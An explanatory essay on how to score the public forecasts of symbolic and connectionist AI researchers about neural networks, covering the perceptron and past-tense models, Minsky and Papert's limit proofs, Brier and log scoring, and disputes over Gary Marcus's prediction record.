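# Track records of symbolic and connectionist AI researchers, and how to weight their forecasts

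## The two schools of AI and what each expected of neural networks

Artificial intelligence (AI), the effort to build machines that can do what takes intelligence in people, has had two main schools since the 1950s. Researchers in symbolic AI build intelligence from explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them, and have mostly written those rules by hand. Connectionists expect intelligence to come from training neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Training uses examples to set the strengths of the connections. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the symbolic school grew out of a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, and the connectionists emerged in the years after it. The two schools competed for funding, each convinced that it was on the path to general intelligence.

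Members of both schools have made public predictions about neural networks. Some were about what networks would soon do, and others about what they would never do, or not do without help. Enough time has passed to check many of these predictions. To decide how much the results should change our trust in the same people's next forecasts, we start with what the schools disagree about.

### One task, done both ways

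Suppose the task is to turn "walk" into "walked". A symbolic programmer starts from the rule for regular English verbs, which have three spoken past-tense endings. A verb that ends in a t or d sound gains a syllable ("melted"), a verb that ends in any other unvoiced consonant gains a t sound, and all the rest gain a d sound. "Walk" ends in a k sound, which is unvoiced, so the program adds t. Irregular verbs such as "go" are in a separate list that the program checks first. Anyone can open the program and read the rule. The rule also works immediately on verbs that nobody has used before, such as "rick", which becomes "ricked".

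In 1986 two psychologists gave the same job to a neural network. Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, used 460 input units for the sound of the base form and 460 output units for the sound of the past tense. Each unit stands for a short pattern of sounds, such as a stop consonant followed by a vowel followed by a nasal, which is the pattern in "came". Every input unit has a connection to every output unit, 211,600 connections in all, and each connection carries a number, its weight. For output unit *i*, the program adds up the weights from all the input units that are on:

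net_i = Σ_j a_j · w_ij

Here a_j is 1 if input unit *j* is on and 0 if it is off, and w_ij is the weight of the connection from *j* to *i*. The output unit then comes on with probability

p_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net_i − θ_i)/T))

where θ_i is the unit's threshold and T is a constant that controls how much chance enters. If the sum equals the threshold, the odds are even. If it exceeds the threshold by three times T, the unit comes on about 95 per cent of the time.

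All the weights start at zero, so the output is little better than random at first. To train the network, the program presents a verb with its correct past tense and compares each output unit with the right answer. If a unit is right, nothing changes. If a unit stayed off when it should have come on, the program adds 1 to the weight from every active input unit and lowers the threshold by 1. If a unit came on when it should have stayed off, the program does the reverse. Rumelhart and McClelland went through ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, ten times, and then through a list of 420 verbs 190 times. They never supplied a rule. Current networks have many layers of units and use a more elaborate procedure, backpropagation, to work out which weights to change, but training still consists of making small changes to the weights, over many examples, to reduce the errors.

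By the end of training, the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. On 86 verbs that were not in its training set, it got more than 90 per cent of the sound features right, and for 60 of the 72 regular ones the correct past tense was among its strong responses. Partway through training, it began applying the regular pattern to irregular verbs it had earlier got right, making errors such as "comed", as small children do. It later produced the correct irregular forms again. The network also produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail", an error no rule program would make.

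### The two theses and the forecasts they imply

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, stated their school's central claim in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). They define a physical symbol system as a machine, much like a general-purpose computer, that holds structures made of symbols and runs processes that create, copy, change and destroy them. The structures can stand for objects outside the machine, and some describe processes that the machine can carry out. Their *physical symbol system hypothesis* is that such a system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They mean that anything that shows general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system, and that any large enough symbol system can, with further organisation, show general intelligence. They offered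 this as an empirical claim that could be false, compared it with the germ theory of disease, and thought that twenty years of programs had not yet revealed any limits it might have.

The connectionist counterpart came from the parallel distributed processing (PDP) group, whose volumes began to appear in 1986. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton argued that a network's knowledge lies in its connection strengths, and that learning is a search for strengths that let simple units behave as though they knew the rules. Rumelhart and McClelland compared a grammatical rule to the geometry of a honeycomb, which describes the result well but is not part of the process by which balls of wax press on each other.

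These two theses lead to different forecasts about errors like "membled". Someone who accepts the "necessary" half of Newell and Simon's hypothesis would blame the error on the network's lack of a variable, a slot that can hold any verb as x can hold any number. They would expect the network to keep failing on cases unlike its examples, and a bigger network of the same kind to fail too. That is a limit claim, a statement that a class of systems cannot do something, and it usually comes without a date. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known argument of this sort in 1988. A connectionist would blame the same error on the network's size, data or learning procedure. Rumelhart and McClelland suspected that extra connections among the output units would filter such answers out.

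The theses can even make opposite predictions about the same children. McClelland and Patterson describe an example in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*. The psychologist Steven Pinker and colleagues hold that people use a rule system alongside a memory for words. They predict that children acquire the regular ending suddenly and apply it uniformly, whatever the verb sounds like or means, and that brain damage can impair the rule system separately. The connectionist account predicts the opposite on each point.

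Both schools left room to accommodate results that seemed to go against them. Newell and Simon's phrase "on analysis" means that a successful network may count as a symbol system once someone has looked inside it. They themselves remarked that rival theories in psychology were vague enough to absorb into their own. In a 2001 book, which he summarises in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus distinguished networks that contain machinery that maps onto operations over variables from networks that do not. In his survey, the models that captured the facts were the ones with that machinery. Unless it specifies which networks lack symbols, Newell and Simon's hypothesis rules out very little. On the PDP side, McClelland and colleagues did not deny that thought has a sequential, rule-like level, but they took descriptions at that level to be approximations,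 in the way that physics can describe atoms without mentioning what is inside them.

In 1986, computers were too slow to test the connectionist thesis very far. Training the past-tense network took 260 hours of computer time, and Rumelhart and McClelland estimated that using a less constrained method of reading its answers throughout would have taken more than three years. In 2012, AlexNet, a network with 650,000 units, won a photo-classification contest with an error rate of 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up, according to IEEE Spectrum. *Scaling* means making networks more capable by adding computation, data and size. A *language model* is a network that its developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and reason. Much of the later argument between the schools is about how capable scaling can make language models.

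A third option, the *neurosymbolic system*, connects a neural network to explicit symbolic machinery such as search, code or a program that checks proofs. For example, OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's cube in 2019 using a trained network to control the hand and a conventional algorithm to work out the solution.

### Architecture and pace are separate beliefs

A researcher's view of which architecture intelligence needs does not determine how soon they expect it to be built. Both schools had early optimists. In 1958 the New York Times quoted Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network called the perceptron, as saying that it would be the first device to think like the human brain. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT, whom most histories class as a symbolic researcher, wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. By the 2010s, symbolic researchers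 tended to doubt that progress would be fast, while connectionists tended to expect it. Andrew Ng, who had led AI groups at Google and Baidu, suggested in 2016 that AI could do, now or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought. This split between the schools was particular to that period, and plenty of people did not fit it.

| Forecaster | What intelligence needs | Expected pace |
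|---|---|---|
| Newell and Simon (1975) | Symbols | Continuous progress, no limit yet apparent |
| Rosenblatt (1958) | Networks | Fast |
| Minsky | A mixture (1991) | Fast (1967) |
| Ng (2016) | Mainly networks | Fast, for tasks of under a second |
| Marcus (2018) | Networks and symbols together | Slow |
| LeCun | Networks, but of another kind than language models | Slow, if language models are the route |
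| Chollet | Networks joined to a search over programs | Slow, if scaling language models is the only method |
| Dreyfus | Something that explicit rules cannot capture | Slow or never, for symbolic programs |

Minsky is the hardest to place in either school. In 1951 he built what Akst, in *Machine, Learning, 1951*, calls the first known artificial neural network, a machine with 40 artificial neurons in which simulated rats learned a maze. In 1969 he co-wrote the most famous critique of perceptrons. In *Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy* (1991), he rejected both pure positions and wanted systems with both connectionist and symbolic parts. He thought pure networks were bad at reasoning and pure logic was bad at rough analogy.

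Marcus's own words don't support his reputation as an enemy of neural networks. "Symbols won't cut it on their own, and deep learning won't either," he wrote in Nautilus. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, and a company he founded had used it. He objected to the idea that it might reach general intelligence by itself with more time and data. He was pleased that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said the method needed to be extended to reasoning and causality.

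Yann LeCun, whose networks read cheques for American banks, still expects intelligence to come from networks but doubts that language models will lead to it. François Chollet, who wrote the widely used neural-network library Keras, shares that doubt and wants to combine networks with a search over programs. His preferred architecture is close to Marcus's, though few people would call him a symbolic researcher. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, belonged to neither school. From the 1960s he attacked symbolic AI, arguing that human skill rests on bodily know-how that nobody can write down as rules. His pessimism about AI was mainly about the symbolic approach, so he should not be counted among the symbolic researchers who doubted networks.

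### Reading a forecaster's school from outside

When two experts disagree about whether some kind of network will ever reason reliably, their schools are among the few relevant facts available to a reader who cannot follow the argument. If ten researchers predict failure, all because they think reasoning needs explicit variables, the reader has something closer to one opinion than to ten. If a researcher would have predicted failure whatever the latest experiments showed, the reader can learn little about those experiments from the prediction. Both points apply equally to ten connectionists who predict success because scaling worked last time. The shared premise may still be true, since people often join a school because its arguments are good.

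Outsiders tend to learn about each school from its rivals. Ashok Goel, a computer scientist who has watched the dispute since he was a doctoral student in the 1980s, complains in *Looking back, looking ahead* that each camp creates and attacks a caricature of the other. Symbolic critics attack a particular algorithm, such as backpropagation, although connectionists are committed to learning associations from data with little prior knowledge, by whatever algorithm. Connectionists attack the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that encoded the knowledge of a profession such as medicine, although the symbolic school is committed to using knowledge in reasoning and learning, in whatever format. A critic who shows that one network design cannot do something has made a sound prediction about that design, which should not count for or against the critic as a prediction about networks in general.

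Goel seems to sympathize somewhat with symbolic AI, but he makes the same charge against both camps, and their public exchanges support it. By Marcus's account, LeCun accused him in 2018 of hating deep learning. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, an education company that Ng founded, called Marcus a "standard bearer of logic-based AI", which omits half of what he was asking for.

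Goel notes that connectionists may present a network as free of prior knowledge when symbolic researchers find knowledge in its wiring and input features. The past-tense network supports both readings. It contains no rule, but Rumelhart and McClelland chose the sound features, cut them from 1,210 to 460, and deliberately blurred them so that what the network learned from one verb would carry over to similar ones.

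Because these labels are so loose, sorting researchers by school after the outcomes are known can bias the comparison. For example, eight researchers might each have predicted that networks would fail at something. Four clearly belong to the symbolic school, and four are hard to place, as Minsky is. Two in each group were wrong, so school made no difference to accuracy. Someone who knows the outcomes might then classify the two hard cases who were wrong as symbolic and the two who were right as cautious connectionists. The symbolic school would then have four errors in six forecasts, and the connectionists none in two. This can happen without dishonesty, because being wrong about networks is part of the popular image of a symbolic researcher. The safeguard is to place people on both axes using only what they had written or built before the forecast, and to keep the mixed cases in a separate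 category.

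## How a statement about neural networks becomes a prediction that can be scored

Many of the best-known statements about AI are too vague to score. An exception is Newell and Simon's 1958 prediction that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that lists failed forecasts, records that the strongest programs of 1968 played well below master level and that the breakthrough came only with IBM's Deep Blue in 1997.

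The forecast was wrong by 29 years, but anyone could check it because it specified a class of system (digital computers), a task (chess), a threshold for success (being world champion) and a date (1968). It lacked only a probability. We can't tell whether Newell and Simon thought the event 60 or 99 per cent likely, and a wrong forecast scores much worse at 99 per cent than at 60.

Statements about neural networks often don't specify which systems they cover. In February 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote a post called *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*. Todd gave questions that Marcus had used to show AI's failings to o1, an OpenAI model then available for $20 a month. One question asked for a table of every US state with its population, area and median household income. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, left out several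 states, while o1 listed all 50. A claim that AI fails at this task was therefore already false, even though GPT-4o did fail at it.

Thresholds cause a similar problem. A network that answers a question correctly nine times in ten "can" answer it by one standard and "can't do so reliably" by another, so two people may argue for years without noticing that they agree on its accuracy.

Some modern forecasts come close to having all five elements. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus predicted that by the end of that year no single system would solve more than four of the tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. He put this forecast in his "high confidence" group, which might mean 80 per cent or 99. The same group includes his forecast that "reasoning flubs will continue to haunt generative AI", which has no threshold, so a handful of embarrassing errors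 would make it true.

### Five kinds of statement

Marcus's comments on Sora, OpenAI's video generator, show how easily one kind of statement turns into another. When OpenAI announced Sora in February 2024, he reported a present failure, its trouble with physics. He also predicted that the trouble wouldn't go away, which is close to a limit claim because it has no date. His list for 2025 included a timed forecast that Sora would continue to have trouble with physics that year.

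One clear success by a system in the named class refutes a *limit claim* ("networks cannot do this"), but failures never quite confirm it.

A *timed forecast* is a statement that something will or will not happen by a given date. It can be scored on that date, or sooner if the event happens first. For example, Newell and Simon forecast that a computer would be chess champion by 1968, so if one had become champion in 1964, they would already have been right.

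A *conditional claim* has a form like "networks will not do this without built-in variables". Only a network that succeeds without built-in variables would refute this claim. If a network with them succeeds, the claim could still be true, but the result doesn't show that the variables were necessary. Failure without them also fits the claim, although the cause may have been something else, such as too little data. The best support would come from two systems that differ only in the variables, where only the one with them succeeds. The forecaster also has to settle in advance whether a variable that emerges during training counts as built in, since otherwise both schools could claim the result.

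A *proposed remedy*, such as "join networks to symbolic machinery", is advice. It becomes a prediction when someone says, for example, that a system with the remedy will beat one without it on a given test, using the same data and computing power. Marcus also predicted that neurosymbolic AI would become "much more prominent" in 2025, but that forecast is about the remedy's popularity, and a remedy can become popular without working. When a hybrid does work, symbolic and connectionist researchers disagree about who deserves the credit.

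A *report of a present failure* is already true or false when someone makes it. If GPT-3 got a question wrong in 2020, the report of that error stays true however well later models do. The person who reported it also earns no credit as a forecaster if the next model gets the question wrong, because they didn't predict that it would. Readers still tend to take a list of failures as a forecast, and I suspect the writer often means it as one.

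The blogger Scott Alexander describes an exchange with Marcus about this in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022). Alexander had predicted that updates would quickly fix the flaws in DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, because later versions of GPT had fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's earlier lists. Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer to any given example had risen, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone.

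Marcus's reply could be correct. A company might train its next model on the published examples, which could fix those errors without fixing their cause. But the reply replaces a statement about particular questions with a limit claim about something nobody can observe directly. To score the new claim, we would need to know which test, on fresh examples, would convince Marcus that the underlying problem was gone.

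### Scoring a probability

When a forecaster does state a probability, there are two standard ways to score it. Both use *p*, the stated probability that an event will happen, and *o*, the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Brier score = (p − o)²

Log score = −ln(p) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

A lower score is better on both measures. Suppose two researchers forecast whether a network will pass some test by the end of the year. One puts the probability at 0.05 and the other at 0.30.

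| Forecast | Brier score if it passes | Log score if it passes | Brier score if it fails | Log score if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.49 | 1.20 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

If the network passes, both researchers were wrong to think a pass unlikely, but the one who said 0.30 scores much better. If it fails, the one who said 0.05 scores slightly better. Over many such forecasts, the researcher who says 0.05 gets the better Brier score if networks pass fewer than 17.5 per cent of the tests. For the log score, the threshold is about 14.6 per cent, because it penalizes confident errors more heavily.

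Under both scores, forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating or hiding their confidence. If the true chance of an event is *q*, the expected Brier score of someone who states *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is smallest when *p* = *q*. Someone who always states 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, which is a useful baseline.

The log score has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero gets an infinitely bad score if it happens, and "cannot", taken literally, means a probability of zero. We could instead translate "cannot" as 0.05 or 0.01. The log score after a refutation would then be 3.0 or 4.6, but the difference would come from our translation, not from anything the forecaster said. For most older statements about networks, I think it is better to give a verdict in words than to use these formulas.

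### The undated "cannot" and the undated "will"

A forecaster who says that networks cannot do something, without giving a date, is making a prediction about every future year. One success would refute it, but no number of failures can confirm it, because a success could still come the next year. Only a mathematical proof about an exactly defined class of networks can confirm such a claim, as in the 1969 critique of perceptrons that Minsky co-wrote.

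An undated "will" has the opposite problem to an undated "cannot". "Scaling will eventually produce reasoning" becomes true if that happens, but it can never become false. Symbolic critics of networks tend to say "cannot", and connectionists tend to say "will". Both claims are open until the event happens, so marking the "cannot" as right so far and the "will" as wrong so far would favour the symbolic school for no good reason.

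So someone who makes only undated "cannot" claims can collect misses but never a hit. Their hit rate would be zero even if they were right about everything, so we shouldn't compare it with the hit rate of someone who makes timed forecasts. A fairer record would add how long each open claim has stood and how hard people have tried to refute it. A claim that has stood for ten years gains support if several laboratories spent heavily on the task in that time, but hardly any if nobody attempted it.

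### Seven predictions with two scores

In March 2024 Marcus posted seven short predictions. At the end of the year he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which OpenAI had announced in December but not released. He later asked for a critique from Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs discussion forums. Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction, asked which version looked closer to the truth, and gave Marcus 3.25 out of 7.

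In these predictions, a *moat* is a lasting advantage over competitors, and a *hallucination* is a falsehood that a language model presents as fact.

| Prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score | Habryka's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models at the level of GPT-4 | 0.35 | More than 20 appeared, from over ten companies |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models were a massive advance |
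| Price wars | 1 | Companies competed hard on price |
| Very little moat for anyone | 0.8 | Ambiguous, since the leading companies had stayed the same |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Clearly correct |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Adoption was among the fastest of any technology |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 | Nvidia's profits were enormous, and fewer than seven companies shared most of the total |

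Marcus replied that this was an uncharitable reading, and that anyone could find faults in almost any set of predictions. He was most annoyed about GPT-5. He said that almost everybody had thought it was imminent, and that he had taken a risk by denying it. Prediction markets partly support him. In January 2024, two months before his post, a market gave a 76 per cent chance that GPT-5 would arrive before January 2025. It did not, so the market's Brier score was 0.58.

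Marcus and Habryka read the bracket in "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)" differently. Marcus took it as the definition of a massive advance, so whether the prediction came true depends partly on what OpenAI calls its models. Habryka took it as an example of one, and thought that reasoning models mattered more than a GPT-5 would have. On his reading, the result depends on how much reasoning models improved on GPT-4, and other people in the discussion disagreed about that too.

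Marcus admitted that his forecast of 7–10 models was too low, but said that only about two existed when he wrote and that people found his number surprisingly high. Another participant replied that people who followed chip production had expected dozens since mid-2023. A forecast of "seven or more" would have been correct, but Marcus chose to state an upper limit, and I think it was fair for Habryka to apply it.

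He has a better case on profits. He accused Habryka of inventing a definition by counting Nvidia, a chipmaker, when his review had excluded hardware companies. The original wording supports him, because a split "7–10 ways" matches the 7–10 models in his first prediction. But his own review found that most of the companies involved had lost money, which leaves little profit to split.

On adoption, Marcus argued that many companies had tried AI but that a trial isn't adoption, and that the returns had often disappointed them. Others in the discussion cited surveys showing business use growing by more than 70 per cent a year. But a growth rate doesn't show how widely businesses use AI, and nobody could know by the end of 2024 whether the adoption would last.

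If we give Marcus full marks on GPT-5 and profits and change nothing else, his score rises from 3.25 to 5.15. If we also accept his reading of adoption, it rises to 6.15. Both increases come from how we grade the predictions, without any new information about 2024. Habryka thought that 4 out of 7 would be defensible and that 5 would be a stretch.

One participant suggested that Marcus could have predicted that no public release in 2024 would, by scaling up the initial training on text, improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The participant thought this version of his GPT-5 prediction would have been fairly clearly correct, but that few people they knew would have disagreed with it. It would therefore have been easier to score as correct than the original, but less impressive.

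### A record of 2,218 claims

Marcus told Habryka that he would respond in more detail to a serious, balanced investigation of his predictions over time, going back to an article he published in 1998. The largest attempt so far, Dave Goldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (March 2026), covers the 474 posts that Marcus had published in his newsletter since May 2022. Goldblatt extracted 2,218 claims that he considered testable. Each claim's record gives its date, type (such as "descriptive" or "causal"), target, verdict and time horizon.

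Goldblatt used language models to grade the claims in two separate pipelines, then reconciled the results. He explained the pipelines in a Hacker News discussion that the website frontpage reproduces. The main one used Anthropic's Claude, which graded each claim using its knowledge as of 2 March 2026. The other used ChatGPT, grouped the claims into 164 themes, and compared them with documents published by AI companies. He intended the ChatGPT pipeline as a conservative cross-check, and reported that the two pipelines' results matched on the clearest groups of claims and differed on borderline ones.

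Goldblatt found that Marcus was right more often than wrong where there was evidence to check, and that his specific technical criticisms did best. Of 120 claims about hallucinations, 57 per cent were judged "supported". Of 63 claims about an AI bubble, 41 per cent were judged "contradicted". Claims could also be judged mixed or unresolved, so the rest of each group did not all receive the opposite verdict. Goldblatt thought the evidence went most strongly against the claims that deep learning was "hitting a wall", which Marcus made more often as the contrary evidence accumulated.

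I would be especially careful with the bubble figure. "There will be a crash" has no date, so the lack of a crash by March 2026 can't refute it. A verdict of "contradicted" makes sense only for claims that have a date or describe the present state of the market.

Readers raised several objections, and Goldblatt accepted some of the most serious. No human had verified the verdicts. The Claude pipeline had stored no reasons or sources, so nobody could trace how it reached a verdict. For example, it marked as "supported" a claim that Tesla's product names mislead customers and may cause deaths. Goldblatt could cite government investigations as evidence, but the dataset doesn't contain them. He called the dataset closer to a first draft than a final verdict, useful for seeing patterns across groups of claims but not for judging single ones.

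Goldblatt also conceded that using language models to judge claims about language models is somewhat circular, and said he had no clean answer to this. Models also often disagree with one another. Lenz, a company that sells fact-checking, had five leading models rate 1,000 claims on a four-step scale from true to false, and all five agreed on only 33 per cent of them. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, was 0.64. These weren't Marcus's claims, and a four-step scale makes unanimity harder. Still, the result suggests that choosing a different model could have changed many of Goldblatt's verdicts.

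Several readers complained that Marcus uses small truths to support a large and doubtful conclusion about the whole field. I find this objection the most important, and better sourcing would not answer it. Many of his claims are ones almost everyone accepts, such as that language models make things up. One of the "supported" claims is that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. A writer who makes nine safe claims and one false, sweeping claim is 90 per cent accurate, but a reader who acted on the sweeping claim would still have been misled. One reader proposed linking the claims into chains, so that a true claim would count for less when its author had used it to support a false one. Repetition also distorts the count, since 120 claims about hallucinations are not 120 independent predictions.

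Checking by hand is slower but easier to trust, because a reader who disagrees with a verdict can find the step they object to. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu compares forecasts by Zitron, a journalist who criticises the AI industry, with dated company figures. Luu also discloses his own biases.

### Which statements we grade

A scorer can bias a record by choosing which statements to include. HN Predictions' *The Ledger* (2026) takes its forecasts, on all subjects, from 670 prediction threads on Hacker News. Of the 5,807 forecasts it had graded by late November 2026, 41 per cent had come true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers only the "loudest" forecasts about AI. Five of these had been settled by August 2026, too few to tell us much, and one had come true. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists only forecasts that have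 failed or are still open, so its hit rate is always zero and tells us nothing about the forecasters.

This effect can be strong. Suppose a researcher makes 100 predictions and gets 40 right. Journalists prefer to quote failed predictions, so they quote half of the 60 wrong ones and only one in eight of the 40 right ones. The public then sees 35 predictions, of which 5 were right, and the researcher's hit rate appears to be 14 per cent instead of 40 per cent.

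Forecasters also select which predictions to cite, usually in their own favour. Marcus's review of his past predictions is mostly a list of successes, though he says he was "flat out wrong about investors" because he had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round. The best protection is to pick a document before looking at the outcomes and then grade every prediction in it. This works for a numbered list published in 2024, but it works badly for the 1950s and 1960s because the statements we have from then are mostly ones that people found worth repeating. A poor record from that period should therefore count for less.

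Some forecasters also move the target after the date has passed. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares this with an August 2026 post in which Musk predicted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus calls it the same prediction with a later date. I think the target changed too, since the new version leaves out physical work. Either way, the old forecast was wrong, and the new one is a separate forecast that is still open. The same rule applies to critics of neural networks. If a network passes the test they named, their claim was wrong, and any harder test they name next belongs to a new claim.

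### Five verdicts

HN Predictions sorts forecasts into those that came true, came partly true, did not come true, cannot be resolved or are still pending. The same five verdicts, with slightly stricter rules, work for statements about neural networks:

- Hit: everything the forecaster specified happened, and by the date they gave.
- Partial: the statement has separate parts, and some came true while others didn't.
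- Miss: the date passed and the forecast was wrong, or a system in the named class did what the forecaster said it could not do. An event that comes late is still a miss, but the length of the delay belongs in the reason.
- Open: the date hasn't come, or the statement is an undated "cannot" or "will" that nothing has yet settled.
- Unscorable: the wording doesn't tell us what would settle it, or the statement is a report of a present failure or a piece of advice.

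Every verdict needs a stated reason, so that a reader who disagrees can change the verdict. We should also report how many statements were open or unscorable, not only the share of hits, because a forecaster can avoid misses by being vague. If a statement has no clear threshold but its author and critics agree on what happened, we can accept their account.

By these rules, Marcus's seven predictions for 2024 include two hits, two partials, one miss and two that can't be scored. The hits are the predictions about price wars and hallucinations, on which he and Habryka agree. The prediction about the number of models is a miss, because there were more than ten. "No massive advance" is a partial, since GPT-5 didn't arrive but reasoning models did, and I count those as a large advance. The prediction about profits is also a partial, because the companies that build the models made little or nothing,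 but there was no profit shared among seven to ten of them. The predictions about moats and lasting adoption can't be scored, since "very little" and "modest" have no agreed measure and one year is too short to show what lasts.

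## Predictions about perceptrons and multilayer networks, 1958 to 1990

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York. It was the first neural network to attract many public predictions, and his supporters and critics disagreed about what such machines would ever do.

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis based partly on interviews with the people involved, describes the Mark 1, the first perceptron built in hardware. The Mark 1 took up a whole room and had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. Each association unit had fixed connections, mostly wired at random, from up to 40 sensors, and it turned on if its total input reached a threshold. Only the connections from the association units to the response units could change, and each of these had its own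 motor to adjust its weight.

The standard form of the learning rule changes the weights and thresholds only after an error. Rumelhart and McClelland later used it for their past-tense network. Rosenblatt conjectured that if any setting of the weights would classify all the examples correctly, the rule would find such a setting after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky later recalled that he did not believe this at first. The conjecture was proved, so Rosenblatt's most technical prediction was correct. The theorem does not cover cases where no such setting exists.

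### What Rosenblatt and the newspapers claimed

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research, which was paying for Rosenblatt's perceptron project, presented it to the press in Washington. The Mark 1 did not exist yet, so Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM 704 computer. In 97 of 100 trials, the program correctly reported whether a square was on the left or the right of its field of view. Olazaran explains that the program grouped pictures by how much they overlapped on the sensors. It could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size in random positions.

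The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Five days later, a second article, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, attributed forecasts to Rosenblatt himself. According to the article, he expected later perceptrons to recognise people and call out their names. He reportedly considered printed pages, longhand letters and spoken commands within reach, and thought instant translation of speech needed only one more step, though a difficult one.

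Rosenblatt was also enthusiastic in his own papers, but less specific. In 1958 he wondered in print where the perceptron's capabilities stopped. In 1959 he wrote that for the first time there was "a machine which is capable of having original ideas". This was a claim about the present rather than a forecast, and it greatly overstated the abilities of a program that could tell left from right. In his 1962 book he compared the popular press to a "pack of happy bloodhounds" and complained about headlines such as one in Oklahoma that called the machine a Frankenstein monster. His complaint was about the tone of the coverage and doesn't amount to a denial of the forecasts about names and translation.

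Whether those forecasts came true depends on what counts as a perceptron. Machines like the Mark 1, with one layer of adjustable connections, never did any of the things predicted. But Rosenblatt also used the word for networks with several adjustable layers, with connections inside a layer, or with feedback. His colleague David Block wrote in 1970 that a perceptron enthusiast would not consider the simple machine typical. Under this broader definition, perceptrons read the handwriting on bank cheques in the 1990s, came close to human accuracy at matching faces by 2014, and translated speech almost immediately by the mid-2010s.

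Rosenblatt gave no dates, so the forecasts about faces and handwriting count as hits. They shouldn't earn him much credit, because a forecast with no date can never be scored as a miss. The forecast about translation is a partial hit, since translation arrived but took more than half a century and many inventions, far more than the one step predicted. The Navy's list is also a partial hit, since networks can now control walking robots, talk, see and write, but nobody has shown that one is conscious.

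### What Minsky and Papert proved

In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert, a colleague at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of networks with one adjustable layer. The simplest example of the kind of limit they studied is *exclusive-or*, a function of two inputs that should be 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Suppose a single threshold unit receives the two inputs directly, through weights w₁ and w₂, and comes on when the weighted sum is at least θ. To compute exclusive-or, it must satisfy four conditions:

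| Inputs | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. Therefore no weights can satisfy all four conditions, however long the training lasts.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This *hidden unit* comes on only when both inputs are on, and it has a connection of −2 to the output unit. The inputs keep their direct connections of 1 to the output unit, whose threshold is 0.5. If one input is on, the output unit receives 1 and comes on, but if both are on, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off.

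Rosenblatt's design can compute exclusive-or, although people often summarise the book as a proof that perceptrons can't. An association unit connected to both inputs can do the job of the hidden unit. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how much of the picture the association units would need to cover. They called the largest number of sensors connected to any one association unit the *order* of the perceptron. They wanted the order to stay small, because the appeal of the design was that it combined many small, local observations. Without some such restriction there would be nothing to prove, since one unit connected to the whole picture could compute the answer by itself.

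They showed that computing *parity*, whether the number of active sensors is odd or even, requires at least one association unit connected to every sensor. On the Mark 1, which had 400 sensors, that unit would need 400 connections, ten times the maximum its builders allowed.

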